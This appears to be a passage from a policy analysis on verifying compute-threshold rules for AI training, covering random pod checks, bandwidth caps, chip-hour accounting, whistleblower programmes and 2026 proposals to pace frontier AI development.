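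Tiered coverage is much harder for this operator to evade, because the operator doesn't know which pod the verifier will check next. Provider billing, current probes on randomly chosen pods and a few hundred re-runs a month would probably be enough to expose a pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP. Full coverage would add a complete account of chip-hours, which matters most for smaller or slower runs.

A state-backed operator could defeat both of the cheaper designs. Scher and Thiergart consider a run divided among 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each. Each site would have about 5% of the threshold computing speed in the revoked US order's definition. Even if dividing the run made it 30% slower, the 20 sites would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days.

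If a state might cheat, tiered coverage needs bandwidth limiters that the operator can't alter, inspectors who look for hidden links, and network taps on uncapped pods. Full coverage needs similar equipment on every pod. Nobody has tested either system against a government. Until someone does, rival states have good reason to apply lighter rules to a fleet only where the verifier's own equipment enforces the bandwidth cap.

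### How many pods to check

Random checks are the cheapest way to watch an uncapped inference fleet. The formula for sampling re-run requests also works for pods, with an allowance for checks that miss training. If a fraction s of the pods are training in secret, and a check on one of them recognises it with probability d, the chance that n checks find at least one is:

**1 − (1 − s × d)^n**

If a covert training run needs a tenth of the pods, and checking any of those pods always detects it, a check on a randomly chosen pod has a 90% chance of missing the run. The chance that 29 such checks all miss it is 4.7%, so together they have a 95% chance of detecting it.

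| Share of pods in the covert run | Checks needed if they always recognise training | Checks needed if they recognise it half the time | Chance of detection if the verifier makes only the smaller number of half-reliable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 29 | 59 | 77% |
| A hundredth | 299 | 598 | 78% |

As with re-runs, the number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the fleet, though a small fleet needs slightly fewer because the verifier won't pick the same pod twice. If ten of 100 pods are training, 25 checks are enough.

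An operator with a million H100s could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP by using about a tenth of the chips for a month or 0.8% of them for a year. Each check is less likely to find the slower run, but the verifier has twelve times as long to catch it. If the verifier makes 29 checks every month, it has a 95% chance of catching the fast run and a 94% chance of catching the slow one. Splitting a run among ten operators doesn't reduce the chance of detection much, as long as the verifier checks all ten at the same rate.

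With one check a day, the verifier would find the month-long run after ten days on average, when it was a third finished. Baker and colleagues estimate that detecting violations twice as fast costs about twice as much with most methods. They also point out that saving a few hours helps little if the parties then take days to discuss the result.

The calculation assumes that checks are unannounced. An operator could pause a training job, save its state and resume serving within minutes, so an inspector who waited an hour at the gate might find only inference. Sealed meters that store their readings would solve this, because the verifier could pick a pod and check its readings for a past date. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read such logs on site while the owner supervises.

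The calculation also assumes that one failed check doesn't make the next more likely to fail. If a disguise fools the probe on one pod, it may fool the same probe on every pod, and then 598 checks are no better than one. Using two different methods, such as a current probe and a re-run, would help more than doubling the number of checks. Reinforcement learning is also hard to detect, because most of its chips really are doing inference. If only 15% of the pods in a run update weights, a run that occupies a tenth of the fleet takes 199 checks to find.

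Finally, the verifier has to know about every pod. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably find a site that size by its power use. Scher and Thiergart would instead track advanced chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 plants make them. Baker and colleagues also propose checking the location and owner of randomly chosen chips from manufacture until disposal.

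False alarms are manageable at this scale. If a check wrongly flags 3% of serving pods, 29 checks on an honest fleet produce about one false alarm. Baker and colleagues would respond to an alarm by first asking for clarification and then, if necessary, conducting a focused investigation or more intrusive checks. In extreme cases, they would have the operator switch off some or all of its clusters while the investigation continued.

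### Combining the methods

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did no large amount of undeclared work, and that no large clusters are hidden. An evader will exploit whichever task has the weakest checks, so excellent monitoring of known pods is of little use if a state has 100,000 chips that nobody has counted.

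They propose six largely independent layers of evidence for these tasks:

- security features in the chips
- network taps
- sensors such as power meters, combined with re-running declared work
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

A rule that covers only AI development doesn't need the full set of checks. According to Baker and colleagues, the verifier could establish how much computing goes to development and how much to other uses, then examine only the development part in detail. The verifier wouldn't have to confirm that a chatbot used the model its operator claimed. To establish the split, they suggest classification by cloud providers and locking chips into groups that are impractical for training. But they consider classification alone too coarse to complete any of the four tasks, so it needs support from other layers.

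The three layers based on people are especially useful for light coverage, because a whistleblower programme costs about the same whether it covers one hall or fifty. Many people may know about a large training run; Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3. If random checks had a 77% chance of exposing a run and a whistleblower programme had an independent 50% chance, the combined chance would be 89%. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblowing may become less effective as AI systems take over engineering work and fewer people know what the chips are doing.

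Scher and Thiergart combine bandwidth caps, re-runs and classification in a single chip-hour account, using each method to explain part of the fleet's time. Caps are particularly helpful because the verifier doesn't need to know what work a capped pod did or how efficiently it did it.

The table applies this method to a hypothetical operator with a million H100s over 90 days.

| Part of the fleet | Chips | Evidence | Chip-hours left unexplained |
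|---|---|---|---|
| Capped serving pods | 500,000 | Limiters and cable inspections | 0 |
| Training clusters | 300,000 | Logs and re-runs that explain 96% of the time | 26 million |
| Uncapped serving halls | 150,000 | 29 random checks that find no training | Up to 32 million |
| Chips switched off | 50,000 | Power meters | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | Up to 58 million |

The table includes 10% of the uncapped halls' time because 29 clean checks can't rule out a smaller share with 95% confidence. The total is below the 69 million chip-hours needed for 10^26 FLOP, so the operator passes. With 299 clean checks, the figure for those halls would fall to about three million chip-hours.

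Over a full year, the operator would fail because the training clusters alone would leave 105 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for one and a half hidden runs. Closer monitoring of the serving halls would not reduce that figure, so light coverage of inference would not be the main weakness. The operator would pass comfortably if the rule concerned only runs the size of Grok 4's, which take 347 million chip-hours on H100s.

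### Objections from operators

Operators would probably object first to losing flexibility. At $2 per chip-hour, the spare time in a million-chip serving fleet with DeepSeek's daily pattern is worth $3.2 billion a year, and a permanent cap would keep the operator from using that time for large training runs. The loss would be smaller than that, since capped pods could still generate synthetic data or run experiments that fit inside a pod. Operators could also choose random checks over caps for the halls they expect to convert.

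Trade secrets are a harder problem. Training logs can reveal a developer's methods, and the UN board warns that even a site's location or computing capacity can reveal strategically important information. Tiered coverage reduces this exposure, because a bandwidth reading from a serving pod reveals nothing about the model inside it. Training clusters would still need closer audits, though doing them in an on-site room could limit what information leaves the building. Baker and colleagues argue that a list of chips is much less sensitive than the code and weights, and point out that the United States and Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

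Customers' privacy is at risk mainly when the verifier re-runs requests, because someone has to keep the prompts. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run doesn't, and that the law on such monitoring is underdeveloped. To limit the intrusion, Baker and colleagues suggest that large customers could keep their own logs, operators could delete records after a few days, and the verifier could use hashes to choose a small sample to store without seeing the prompts. They estimate that storage would add about 0.01% to the cost of inference.

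Another suggestion is to exempt small customers' data and check the identities of a few of these customers to confirm that they are real. This would leave a gap, because small customers might not notice if the operator gave them a smaller model and used the spare chips for something else. Caps and current probes don't involve prompts, so they avoid the privacy problem and are a better starting point for most of the serving fleet.

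### Proposals made in 2026

Compute-threshold laws now in force apply to models, so none sets lighter duties for inference chips than for training chips. In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). A testing requirement wouldn't need to distinguish chips by use.

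The closest proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants companies to "pace" AI, meaning to delay when it reaches a given level of ability. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, August 2026) suggests requiring companies to devote a minimum share of their computing to outside customers. A minimum of 100% would amount to a pause because it would leave no computing for research.

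Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the accounting such a rule would need. Companies would log the chip-hours of every job, classify them by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the results. In the blog edition, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15% cap on research into more capable AI, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (runaway progress driven by AI doing AI research) by about a year.

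Sorting work by purpose handles reinforcement learning better than measuring chips does. Dean and Larsen count the inference a company uses to develop more capable models as capability research. They also count customer requests whose outputs go into training. In their example of a company before pacing, capability research takes 66% of computing, including 2% for these customer requests. Their proposal would restrict serving very little, but it resembles full coverage in that companies would have to log serving as carefully as research.

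A cap would also give companies a strong reason to label research as customer service. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported using 15% for research might actually be using 21%. An error that size might be tolerable for a cap on shares but would be far too large for a rule about individual runs, since 6% of a million H100s could perform seven runs of 10^26 FLOP in a year.

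In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly all pacing plans need audited disclosures of compute allocation, because companies could otherwise do restricted work on unmonitored chips. The American think tank IFP proposes incentives for companies to move computing and staff to other goals, including inference and new applications, if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk.

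The economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) raises doubts about always protecting customers' share of computing. In the model, under some conditions, taking computing for safety research from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research, which would make customers wait longer for better models. A fixed minimum for customers could rule out that choice.

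None of these plans has general support. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody has settled what pacing would mean. An international version faces a bigger obstacle. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September, according to Hsiao (2026) in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*, and the executive who had proposed one conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might not be achievable.
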